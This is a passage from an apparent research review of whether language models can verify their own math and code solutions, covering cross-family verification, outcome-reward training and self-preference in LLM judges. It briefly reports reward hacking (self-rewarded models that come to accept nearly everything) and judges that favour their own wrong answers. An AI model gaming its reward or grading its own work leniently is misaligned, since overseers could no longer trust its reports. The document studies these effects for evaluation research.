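The 108 cross-family pairs also provide fewer than 108 independent data points. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so the pairs have only 54 distinct similarity values, all from the same 12 models. The embedding model is another weakness because by default it reads only the first 384 tokens of a text. Unless the researchers changed that setting, they compared only the openings of long solutions, where a model may still be restating the problem.

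A second analysis in the appendix is more convincing in one respect, because differences in the solvers' accuracy, or in how subtle their errors are, can't easily explain its result. In this analysis, Lu and colleagues measured similarity by how predictable the solver's text is to the verifier, using the average log-probability that the verifier assigns to each token. Some solvers write text that is predictable to every model, so they subtracted each solver's average across all verifiers. The analysis therefore largely compares different verifiers judging the same solver.

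Verifiers still accepted more wrong solutions when a solver's text was more predictable to them, with a slope of +0.46 across families and +0.24 within them. The slope for verifier gain was −0.18 across families and close to zero (+0.04) within them. Differences between verifiers could still explain these results, because a model for which most text is predictable might also be lenient in general. A stronger test would be to have another model rewrite the solutions in a different style while preserving their errors, and check whether the verdicts change.

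### Strong solvers have less room for improvement

A simpler weakness in the comparison of gains is that the gain can't exceed the solver's error rate. That limit is 10 points for a solver that is right 90% of the time and 50 points for one that is right half the time.

When a strong model judges its own solutions, it is judging a strong solver, whereas many of the solvers it judges from other families are weaker. Averaging over all verifiers doesn't remove this problem, even if every solver counts equally. Suppose two models come from different families. The strong one solves 90% of problems and, as a verifier, accepts 95% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The weak one solves 50% of problems and accepts 80% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones. Neither treats its own solutions differently from the other's.

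| Verifier | Solver | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong (itself) | 97.7% | 7.7 points |
| Weak | Weak (itself) | 53.3% | 3.3 points |
| Strong | Weak | 82.6% | 32.6 points |
| Weak | Strong | 91.1% | 1.1 points |

The average gain is 5.5 points in self-verification and 16.9 points across families, although neither model favours itself. Self-verification gains less because the strong model, a good judge, has few mistakes to find, while the weak model, a poor judge, makes many that it can't find. The strong model would still do better to check its own work than to have the other model check it. A large cross-family gain for strong verifiers therefore doesn't mean that a strong solver should use a verifier from another family.

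Within-family results partly control for the mixture of strong and weak models. They also pair strong verifiers with weak solvers, since the Qwen3 models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over a family, they involve the same solvers as self-verification. Lu and colleagues found low gains from both within-family verification and self-verification. If the mixture of strong and weak models explained everything, the within-family gains should have been much larger than the self-verification gains. This is some evidence that shared ancestry reduces the benefit of verification, although the weakest Llama model may leave more room for improvement than the weakest Qwen3 model.

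Room for improvement limits the gain from verification but doesn't predict its size very well. Lu and colleagues found larger within-family and cross-family gains on benchmarks that were easier for solvers, while self-verification gains were essentially unrelated to solver accuracy. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured the room for improvement on video questions as how often at least one sampled answer was right when the majority answer was wrong. This was only weakly related to how much a verifier added over majority voting. The verifier gained 9.4 points on one benchmark with about 11 points of room and lost 2.0 on another with about 14, though that loss was not statistically significant.

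A small gain from filtering can still indicate how well a model checks its work if the solver's accuracy is known. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems and accepts 95% of its correct solutions, and that discarding the solutions it rejects raises accuracy by only one point, to 91%. The odds that a solution is correct then rise from 9 to about 10.1, a factor of 1.12. This means the model accepts about 85% of its wrong solutions, which would be poor verification.

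### Harder errors and shared errors

The objection about room for improvement doesn't apply to the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong solutions a verifier accepts and so doesn't depend on how many there are. The rate does depend on which errors the solutions contain. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly every verifier is more likely to accept wrong solutions from stronger solvers. Strong models may therefore appear lenient toward their own solutions partly because a strong solver's errors are harder to judge.

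Two other papers support this explanation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers that it had not written. The model replaced 99% of the irrelevant answers, 93% of the easy wrong answers and 75% of the hard ones, so its strong tendency to accept answers in the main experiment was not a fixed habit. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and that they often miss a small, local error in an otherwise correct solution. Strong solvers' mistakes are more likely to be errors of this kind.

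To separate difficulty from leniency, a study should have every verifier judge the same wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage*, using six small open models and questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a new context, without knowing which model had written them. They adjusted for each verifier's overall leniency and for how convincing each solver's errors were to all the verifiers.

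All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model. At these ratios, a model that accepts half of the comparable wrong answers by others would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

This is the best control among these experiments, but it covers medical images, not mathematics or code. It also doesn't control for whether the verifier can answer the question itself. A model's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, while some of the other models' wrong answers come from questions it can answer, which makes those errors easy to reject. Adjusting for each verifier's overall leniency doesn't remove this advantage, because the advantage varies from question to question.

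The model may make the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. A verifier might always re-solve the problem and accept any answer that matches its own. If it repeats 79% of its own errors and shares 40% of another model's, its odds of accepting a wrong answer are 5.6 times higher when the answer is its own, even if it has no preference for its own work.

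Long reasoning seems to make models repeat the same wrong answer more often. Althoubi (2026), *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. This is cleaner than comparing base and post-trained models, because the weights don't change. Across five benchmarks and 74,944 samples, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree when reasoning was on, in all ten comparisons. On questions with open answers, the models gave 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off.

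If a model's wrong answers to a question are spread evenly over four values, two wrong attempts will agree a quarter of the time. If 80% of its wrong answers take one value and 20% another, two wrong attempts will agree 68% of the time, so solving the question again is much less likely to expose the error.

The same experiment also supports the objection that reasoning leaves less room for improvement. With reasoning, the choice between different answers could affect the result on 2.7 times fewer problems. Methods for choosing among a model's answers achieved around a quarter of the possible improvement on the main benchmarks, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning did make errors more repetitive, but the benefit shrank mostly because fewer problems were left to improve. The experiment tested selection among answers, not verdicts on finished solutions, so the balance between these two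 causes may differ for self-verification.

### Solutions that run out of tokens

Lu and colleagues limited each output to 8,192 tokens and discarded solutions without a final answer in the required box. A short solution from Llama 3 rarely comes close to that limit, but a reasoning model may reach it before finishing.

Discarding unfinished attempts makes the solver look better and the verifier less useful, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, finishes 780 within the limit and gets 580 right. If unfinished attempts count as failures, its accuracy is 58%. If they are discarded, its accuracy rises to 74%, and the most that verification could add falls from 42 points to 26.

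Discarding unfinished attempts also changes which errors the verifier checks. These attempts probably include many where the model detected a problem and kept working. The wrong solutions that remain are more often ones where it reached an answer quickly and detected no problem. The same model is likely to accept many of these when it checks them, so the measured false positive rate may be higher than it would be with a larger limit.

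Token limits can also cut off verdicts. In *Selecting or Solving?*, an initial limit of 1,024 tokens cut off Qwen3.5-27B's responses when it judged its own work. If researchers count a missing verdict as a rejection, both error rates change for reasons unrelated to judgment. If they drop it, they may lose cases in which the verifier was carefully following up a suspicious step. It would be useful to repeat Lu and colleagues' experiment on reasoning models with several token limits and report how many outputs each limit cuts off.

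### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on models released in 2026, but a few smaller experiments test parts of it. In Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash each wrote eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems and then chose one per problem. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems and chose a correct one for 41.9%. It achieved 36% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for Gemini-3.5-flash.

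Jain presents this as a serious failure of self-verification, but the result can be read more favourably. If the possible improvement is measured from the accuracy of a single solution, the starting point works out to about 35%. GPT-5.4-mini therefore gained about seven points by choosing among its own solutions, though this is well short of what perfect selection would have achieved.

GPT-5.4-mini's starting score is oddly low. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an older model, scored more than twice as high on AIME 2024 with single attempts, so GPT-5.4-mini may have had little opportunity to reason in this experiment. If so, its solutions contained more easily detectable errors than those of a model reasoning at full length, and the result is weaker evidence about the models for which Lu and colleagues expect the smallest gains.

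Jain also reports that a stronger verifier from another family beat self-selection by 3.5 points, while a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. This fits the example above, in which a strong solver should prefer its own judgment to that of a weak outsider. But on 86 problems, these are differences of only three and two problems, far too small to show how capable an outside verifier needs to be.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a larger experiment on software and technical documents, found no clear advantage in having a different model review the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them in a new session, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly higher than Claude on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that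 are real. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest reviewer.

The models found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining models. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the original model outputs.

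More importantly, the experiment used planted errors. It can therefore detect a preference for familiar writing, but it can't measure how much harder it is for a model to find an error when it shares the beliefs that led to that error.

Self-verification may also work better when the second pass contains new information. *VeriHarness* (2026), which deals with long tasks that involve tools, explains that a verifier can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, look up a particular claim, repeat one calculation, or use a checklist based on past failures. Lu and colleagues' verifier received only a question and one solution, so their result doesn't rule out gains from these methods.

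### How independent other families are

The case for cross-family verification depends on models making different mistakes, which current models do to a considerable extent. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), models judged whether completed tasks met a list of requirements, and strong verifiers with similar overall scores had quite different patterns of error. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but more permissive on research tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 remained strict about facts and formatting.

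Different patterns do not make errors independent, though. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation. Ten verdicts therefore provided about as much information as three or four independent ones. If the errors of more accurate models are more alike, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found, the advantage of using another model family could shrink as models improve.

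Models may share fewer errors in mathematics than in other subjects. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered 530 mathematics problems and never all agreed on a wrong answer. On 198 difficult science questions, they did so six times. The researchers judged four of the six to be real shared errors. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram, and in another they set up the same mistaken model of an accelerating wheel. Checking with a model from another family does not help when every model makes the same assumption, but mathematics problems with a final answer seem to leave less room for this.

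## Whether outcome-reward training improves verification or only generation

Lu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen models before and after post-training couldn't isolate the effect of outcome-reward training, because the models had also learned other things. A cleaner test trains copies of one model with different rewards and compares how well they judge solutions. Several groups have done this, mostly with open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their results don't all agree, partly because they measured verification differently.

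### What the reward does and does not credit

During outcome-reward training, a check affects the reward only if it changes the final answer. Suppose a model drafts an answer that is right with probability $q$ and then checks it. As with verdicts, the check accepts right drafts at rate $t$ and wrong drafts at rate $f$. After rejecting a wrong draft, the model finds the right answer with probability $r$. After rejecting a right draft, it ends up with a wrong answer with probability $d$. The check then changes the model's accuracy by

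$$(1-q)(1-f)\,r - q(1-t)\,d$$

The first term counts the wrong drafts that the model catches and repairs, and the second counts the right drafts that it spoils. If $q = 0.6$, $t = 0.95$, $f = 0.5$, $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, repairs add 6 points to accuracy and false alarms subtract 1.5, so training should reinforce the check. On problems so hard that $r$ is only 0.05, the same check lowers accuracy by half a point, so training should discourage it, even though it still catches half of all wrong drafts. A verdict of "incorrect" on a finished solution would be equally useful in both cases, because a user can discard a solution without knowing the right answer.

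Something similar happens as the model improves. With $r$ back at 0.3 but 90% of drafts right, the check causes a loss of 0.75 points. The reward then favours a more lenient check, or none. This is a toy calculation, and a real model can learn to check selectively, but the result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that post-trained models accepted more of their own solutions, both right and wrong.

The reward also passes over mistakes that happen not to affect the final answer. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a model that trains on its own solutions to grade-school word problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, about 16% failed an automatic arithmetic check in the first round, even though the check tolerated some errors and passed any solution whose arithmetic it couldn't read. Selection by final answer alone keeps those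 solutions. After five rounds, accuracy on a harder test, MATH-500, had levelled off at around 47%, compared with 51.2% when the selection also checked the reasoning. (This was repeated fine-tuning on selected solutions, not reinforcement learning, but the two share the same blind spot.)

Outcome-reward training could still improve verification. A model that has become better at solving problems can judge a solution by solving the problem again. Noticing an error in a draft may also draw on the same ability as noticing one in a finished solution, though this has to be tested.

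### Training one copy to solve and another to judge

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in February 2026. They trained two copies each of the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 1,000 steps on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of math problems with known answers. One copy earned reward for solving the problems, and the other only for correctly judging solutions it had just generated, half of them right and half wrong. The researchers left out solutions without a single clear answer and problems on which every attempt had failed.

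They then tested the models on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Verifier | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 |

Averaged over the three model sizes, training to solve barely changed verdict accuracy, while training to judge raised it by 9.2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that better generation doesn't bring better verification. The results for the two smaller models support this well, but those for the 7B model don't. Its verdict accuracy rose by 4.4 points with training to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained with training to judge.

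The advantage of training to judge shrinks with model size, from 16.4 points to 10.5 to 0.7. This may be because transfer only appears once a model is good enough, in which case the main finding may not apply to larger reasoning models. But three models are too few to establish a trend, particularly when one of them got 4.6 points worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to test larger models.

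The judging copies had practised giving verdicts for 1,000 steps, while the solving copies had never been asked for one. Some of the 16.7-point improvement at 1.5B could therefore come from learning the format or how often to say "correct", rather than from finding more errors. True and false positive rates would help separate these explanations, but the table gives only accuracy. If 70% of the solutions were right, a verifier that accepted everything would beat all nine scores in the table.

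### Recovering from planted errors and choosing among answers

Chen and colleagues also tested in-line checking, which outcome reward can in principle improve. They collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 turn it into partial solutions of different lengths with mistakes added. A model was then given each problem and its flawed partial solution to continue, and had to notice and correct the mistakes to succeed.

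The judging copy did much better than the original model, while the solving copy improved only marginally. This is perhaps stronger evidence against transfer than the verdicts, because recovering from a mistake leads to reward in ordinary training. The solving copy may have learned to avoid its own typical mistakes and so seldom had to recover from mistakes like GPT-4.1's. Because the errors were planted, the test doesn't show how often either copy would have corrected itself in normal use.

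The team also tested whether verdicts could improve majority voting. The 1.5B models wrote several solutions per problem and judged each one, and the team chose the final answer by combining each answer's vote count with its verification scores. For the solving copy, adding verdicts lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.2% to 53.0% and on Minerva, a set of science and math questions, from 15.8% to 13.6%. For the judging copy, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench, and stayed the same on Minerva.

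These effects are small. The MATH-500 gain is six problems out of 500. On AIME 2025, the judging copy's improvement from 3.3% to 6.7% is one problem out of 30.

Training the 1.5B model to solve problems raised its majority-vote accuracy without verdicts only from 23.1% to 23.4%, averaged over the four benchmarks. Its accuracy on single attempts may have improved more, since training can make a model reach its most common answer more consistently without changing that answer. Even so, the 1.5B run is a weak test of whether better solving leads to better judging, because it barely improved solving.

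### When the errors change during training

Chen and colleagues also had the 1.5B model judge its own answers throughout training. The solving copy got better at solving the problems but not at judging its own answers. This test measures self-verification directly, but the solutions being judged change during training. Each checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) writes different solutions, with a different share and different kinds of errors. By contrast, every verifier judged the same solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

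A model's verdicts on its own answers can become no more accurate, or even less accurate, during training even though its judgment has improved. This can happen if its errors become harder to detect, as Zhou and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong solvers suggests. Correct solutions can also become harder to judge, because the model starts to solve harder problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect verifiers in outcome-reward training, cites a verifier that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

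It can also create an apparent improvement. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) starts with Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned on 14 million examples, and applies outcome-reward training separately in several subjects. Each model judged its own answers, once from the final answer alone and once with the full chain of thought. The table shows the scores before and after training on math. The last row gives the solver's accuracy, which is also the score a model would get by accepting every answer, if the scores are plain accuracy.

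| Verdicts on own answers | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the final answer | 72.9 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 60.9 |
| From the full chain of thought | 91.8 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 56.2 |
| Accepting everything | 56.0 | 77.7 | 42.7 | 58.5 |

On AIME, the larger share of correct solutions could explain the rise in verification scores by both measures, without any change in judgment. A verifier that accepts 96% of correct solutions and rejects 87% of wrong ones would score 91.8% when 56.0% of the solutions are correct and 93.8% when 77.7% are, which matches the scores with the full chain of thought. Fixed rates of about 90% and 51% would likewise produce the scores from the final answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, no fixed pair of error rates can produce the fall from 73.4% to 56.2%, so the verdicts did change, and they ended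 up less accurate than accepting every solution.

One of the other models is a better test because its AIME accuracy hardly improved, rising from 56.0% to 57.6% after outcome-reward training on tasks that involve using tools over several turns. Its score for judging full chains of thought rose more, from 91.8% to 95.3% on AIME and from 73.4% to 81.1% on GPQA. So outcome reward can improve verification. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes the improvement to the need to evaluate each result a tool returns. That fits the calculation above, because an error message or unexpected result makes it more likely that the model can repair its mistake, so checks earn more reward.

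Training on all the subjects together instead lowered the average score for judging full chains from 83.3% to 58.1%, although the model solved problems about as well as a merger of the separately trained models. Across the trained models, better solvers tended to be better at judging final answers (a correlation of 0.63) and worse at judging full chains (−0.53). With so few models, these correlations are suggestive at best, and the moving-target problem also affects both.

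A fixed set of solutions solves that problem, but a verifier can do well on one source of errors and less well on another. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a verifier trained by reinforcement learning rejected 91.0% of wrong code repairs created by familiar kinds of alteration, but only 74.0% of wrong repairs that independent models had produced naturally. A score on DeepSeek's solutions shows whether a model's general judgment improved, but not how many of its own remaining mistakes it would catch.

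### Other models that learned only to solve

The main evidence against a simple "no transfer" conclusion comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*. They used GRPO to train three models to solve math problems, and had each model judge its own solutions before and after training. They scored these judgments with the balanced F1 described earlier, applied to whole solutions instead of steps. The figures are averages over five benchmarks, or three for the OctoThinker model.

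| Model | Solving accuracy, before | Solving accuracy, after | Self-verification F1, before | Self-verification F1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B-Short-Base | 2.0 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 14.8 | 41.8 | 32.9 | 49.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 44.0 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 38.8 |

OctoThinker and Qwen2.5-7B, both base models without instruction training, became much better at solving problems, and their self-verification scores also rose a lot. Open-Reasoner-Zero had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and its average score fell after more of it.

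The improvements are less impressive than they look, because a coin flip gets an F1 of 50. A verifier that accepts 90% of solutions at random gets only 18, even though it is no worse than chance at telling right from wrong. A base model may also fail to give a usable verdict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more balanced verdicts or better compliance with the prompt rather than better verification.

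This is only part of the improvement, however. Yang and colleagues also report overall verdict accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. We can estimate the two rates from it if we assume that nearly all the model's solutions contained a final answer, since the paper excluded those that didn't. After training, the model accepted about 86% of its correct solutions and rejected about 40% of its wrong ones. A verifier that accepted 86% of solutions at random would have rejected only 14% of the wrong ones.

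The average can mislead, as Open-Reasoner-Zero's results show. On MATH-500, its F1 more than doubled, from 26.7 to 57.1, while its verdict accuracy fell from 79.6% to 52.9%. The same calculation suggests that the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from about 94% to 50%, while the share of wrong ones it rejected rose from 16% to 66%. It had become much stricter but only slightly better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. On AIME 2024, its F1 fell from 45.9 to 14.6. Its solving accuracy had hardly changed, so there was little new ability to transfer, but its verdicts changed a lot. This is what one would expect from a reward that never depends on verdicts, because nothing in training keeps their strictness stable.

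A plausible explanation for these differing results is that the first round of outcome-reward training teaches a base model to reason and to answer in the required form, which helps with any task, including judging. Later rounds may improve solving in ways that help judging less. Chen and colleagues' models had already had instruction training, so they resemble Open-Reasoner-Zero in this respect, but this explanation fits the gain for their 7B model less well.

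### What changes when verdicts earn reward

If outcome reward alone leaves a small model weak at verification, the model may be incapable of judging solutions, or it may simply not have been rewarded for it. Experiments that add a reward for verdicts favour the second explanation. In *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an average self-verification accuracy of 26.8% when trained only to solve problems and 74.5% when also trained to judge its own solutions. Each training batch contained 1,024 problems and only 128 requests for verdicts.

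That comparison probably exaggerates the difference in judgment. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the solution's score, which was 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for an answer without the required box. Random guesses among the three scores would be correct a third of the time, so the solving-only model's 26.8% suggests that it was partly failing to apply the scoring scheme.

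Yang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that makes the probability the model gives to one otherwise unused token, right after the end of a solution, depend on whether the solution is correct. The model therefore doesn't write a verdict. F1 rose to between 72.5 and 79.6 for the three models, and solving accuracy was slightly higher than with GRPO alone. The method worked less well on general questions outside math, where F1 for a 4B model was between 65 and 70 during training.

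The training solutions apparently need to come from the current model. Liu and colleagues found that judging freshly written solutions was crucial to their results, which again suggests that errors change enough during training to matter. The labels also have to come from outside the model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines models rewarded by their own verdicts instead of by a reference answer. Such a model can increase its reward by solving problems better or by approving more of what it already writes, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Without safeguards, the model can end up accepting nearly everything.

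### Whether learning to judge improves solving

Learning to judge solutions seems to improve a model's solving more than learning to solve improves its judging. Chen and colleagues tested both copies of their model on six math benchmarks. The copy trained to judge solved about as many problems as the copy trained to solve, and wrote much less.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
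|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Some results are exceptions to the averages. On AIME 2025, the 7B model scored 18.1% after training to solve and only 11.7% after training to judge. On AMC 2023, another school competition, training to judge left the 7B model 5.6 points behind training to solve and the 3B model 4.2 points behind. Training to solve may still work better for problems that need long solutions.

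Chen and colleagues think the shorter outputs come from better judgment, which lets the model check when it needs to and skip pointless checks. Alternatively, training to solve may make solutions longer, while training to judge leaves their length roughly unchanged. A larger experiment gives some support to the second explanation. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 113,000 math problems. The researchers fine-tuned the model on worked examples and then compared different kinds of further training. After training only to judge, it averaged 22,400 tokens per solution, almost the same as the 22,600 it had averaged before.

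The model's average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 74.0% at the start. Training for 250 steps only to solve raised it to 76.1%, and training only to judge raised it to 75.9%. Training for 145 steps of judging and then 105 steps of solving gave the best result, 79.8%, with only 14,800 tokens per solution. So Chen and colleagues' finding that judging practice is worth about as much as solving practice holds at a larger scale, and combining the two achieves more than the same number of steps of solving alone. The order made little difference in math, although Duo and colleagues emphasise that judging must come first. When they mixed both tasks in the first stage before moving on to solving, the model reached 79.7%. Outside math, separate stages did better than mixing, at 78.1% compared with 75.0%.

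*JudgeRLVR* doesn't show whether solving improves judging, though, because it reports no judging accuracy for any of the models. It also can't show that better judgment caused the improvement in solving. Half of the candidate solutions came from another model, MiMo-7B, so the judging stage exposed the model to a different way of writing solutions, which could have helped by itself.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both judging and solving in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, using Seed-OSS-36B on competitive programming. Training the model to judge programs raised the precision of its verdicts from about 0.78 to 0.89, while the share of correct programs it accepted stayed at about 0.96. The team then trained it to solve problems. Its accuracy reached about 0.38 and kept improving when they allowed longer solutions, whereas without the judging stage it levelled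 off at about 0.33. They hypothesize that the model had become better at evaluating solutions internally. This is the largest of these models, but this experiment, too, tests only whether learning to judge improves solving, not the reverse.

A simpler explanation for why judging helps solving more than the reverse is that training to judge includes much practice at solving, while training to solve includes no practice at giving verdicts. A model can earn reward for a verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, as Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often do, so its reward depends indirectly on getting the right answer. If this is right, the asymmetry is due less to two separate abilities than to what each task requires a model to practise. This probably explains the math results better than the programming results, where, according to Zhang and colleagues, the verifier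 traced the program's execution, tried edge cases and constructed counterexamples.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these experiments covers a frontier model from 2026, and none both holds the errors fixed and tests a model on its own mistakes. To do both, researchers could start with a strong model that hasn't had outcome-reward training and give it brief practice at the verdict format, so that copies trained later wouldn't differ in how well they know the format. They would then train one copy only to solve problems and another only to judge solutions, with several runs of each and checkpoints saved along the way.

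Every checkpoint would judge solutions from every other checkpoint, as well as a fixed set from unrelated models. For the copy trained to solve, the results form a grid with a row for each verifier and a column for each solver, both ordered from early to late. Within a column, only the verifier changes, so any improvement is an improvement in judgment. Comparing results along a row shows whether the solver's errors become harder for the same verifier to catch. The diagonal shows how well each checkpoint judges its own solutions. Researchers would need to report true and false positive rates separately and compare wrong solutions to the same problems, because later checkpoints fail mainly on hard ones.

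If the columns stayed flat while the judging copy improved on the same solutions, outcome reward would be training only generation. If the columns rose about as much as they did for the judging copy, as the 7B result hints, it would be training both generation and verification. If the columns rose while the diagonal stayed flat or fell, outcome reward would be producing better judges whose own mistakes were even harder to catch, and the views in the two preceding sections would both be partly right.

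## Whether models favour their own answers because they are their own

Suppose one model answers 12 to a math problem and another answers 15. The first model then sees both solutions, without names, and picks 12. Its answer may be right. If it is wrong, the problem may be too hard for the model to judge, in which case it might have accepted a wrong answer from any source. The model may also repeat the mistake it made when solving the problem, so that 12 looks right again. Or it may favour 12 because 12 is its own answer.

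Self-preference can mean any of these, and each calls for a different response. If the model is right to prefer its own answer, nothing needs fixing. A model that can't judge hard problems needs more ability or more time to reason, and a model that repeats its mistakes needs an outside verifier. Only favouritism in the strict sense would disappear if the model no longer identified the answer as its own.

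Early studies couldn't separate these causes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described a "self-enhancement bias", a tendency of model judges to favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. But chat replies and news summaries have no answer key, so a judge may have preferred its own text because that text was better.

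### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, instead used tasks with known answers: the 500 math problems of MATH-500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and short Python tasks from MBPP+. The judges were eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

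In the main experiment, the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Each time, it replied with a single letter to pick one of the two answers or a tie, with no chance to reason first. If it picked different answers in the two orders, the researchers counted a tie. If it picked an answer once and a tie once, they counted the answer it picked. None of the 11 judges was a reasoning model.

To separate good choices from bad ones, the researchers looked at comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was right. They defined two measures:

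$$\text{legitimate ratio} = \frac{\text{times the judge picks its own right answer}}{\text{times the judge picks its own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{times the judge picks its own wrong answer}}{\text{times its own answer is wrong and the other is right}}$$

They calculated both for each opponent and averaged over the seven.

Across the 11 models, the correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 on MATH-500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Better solvers also picked their own answers more often, and a larger share of those picks was legitimate. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500, the legitimate ratio was 97.3% according to the full results. (The main text gives 96.57%, which seems to be the figure for Llama-3.3-70B.)

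But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% on MMLU. The rate of this harmful self-preference tended to rise with solving accuracy on both tests, and more weakly on MBPP+. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly prefer their own answers for good reason, but become overconfident when they fail.

The two numbers don't conflict, because they have different denominators. Suppose that in 200 comparisons with exactly one right answer, the judge's answer is right in 190 and its opponent's in the other 10. A judge that always picks its own answer, without comparing the two, has a legitimate ratio of 190/200, or 95%, and a harmful rate of 10/10, or 100%. Its judging accuracy is also 95%.

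This makes the reassuring half of the result weaker than it looks. A high legitimate ratio mostly shows that the judge is a better solver than its opponents. Against Mistral-7B, for example, Qwen2.5-72B's legitimate ratio was 99.1%, but its other scores imply that its own answer was right in about 99.1% of these comparisons, so always picking itself would have given about the same ratio. The same objection applies to the correlation between solving and judging, as it did in Lu and colleagues' self-verification results.

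The harmful rate avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure favouritism alone. It covers only questions that the judge got wrong, and a judge that can't solve a question often can't recognise a right answer to it. Ability doesn't fully explain the rate either, since Llama-3.3-70B, another strong solver, had a harmful rate of only 34% on MATH-500.

### Another model's wrong answer as a baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues reran four earlier studies of self-preference, including the one by Chen and colleagues, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They added a control to measure how often a judge would pick a wrong answer that isn't its own. Although the paper is from 2026, its judges are mostly ordinary open models from 2024, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for news summaries.

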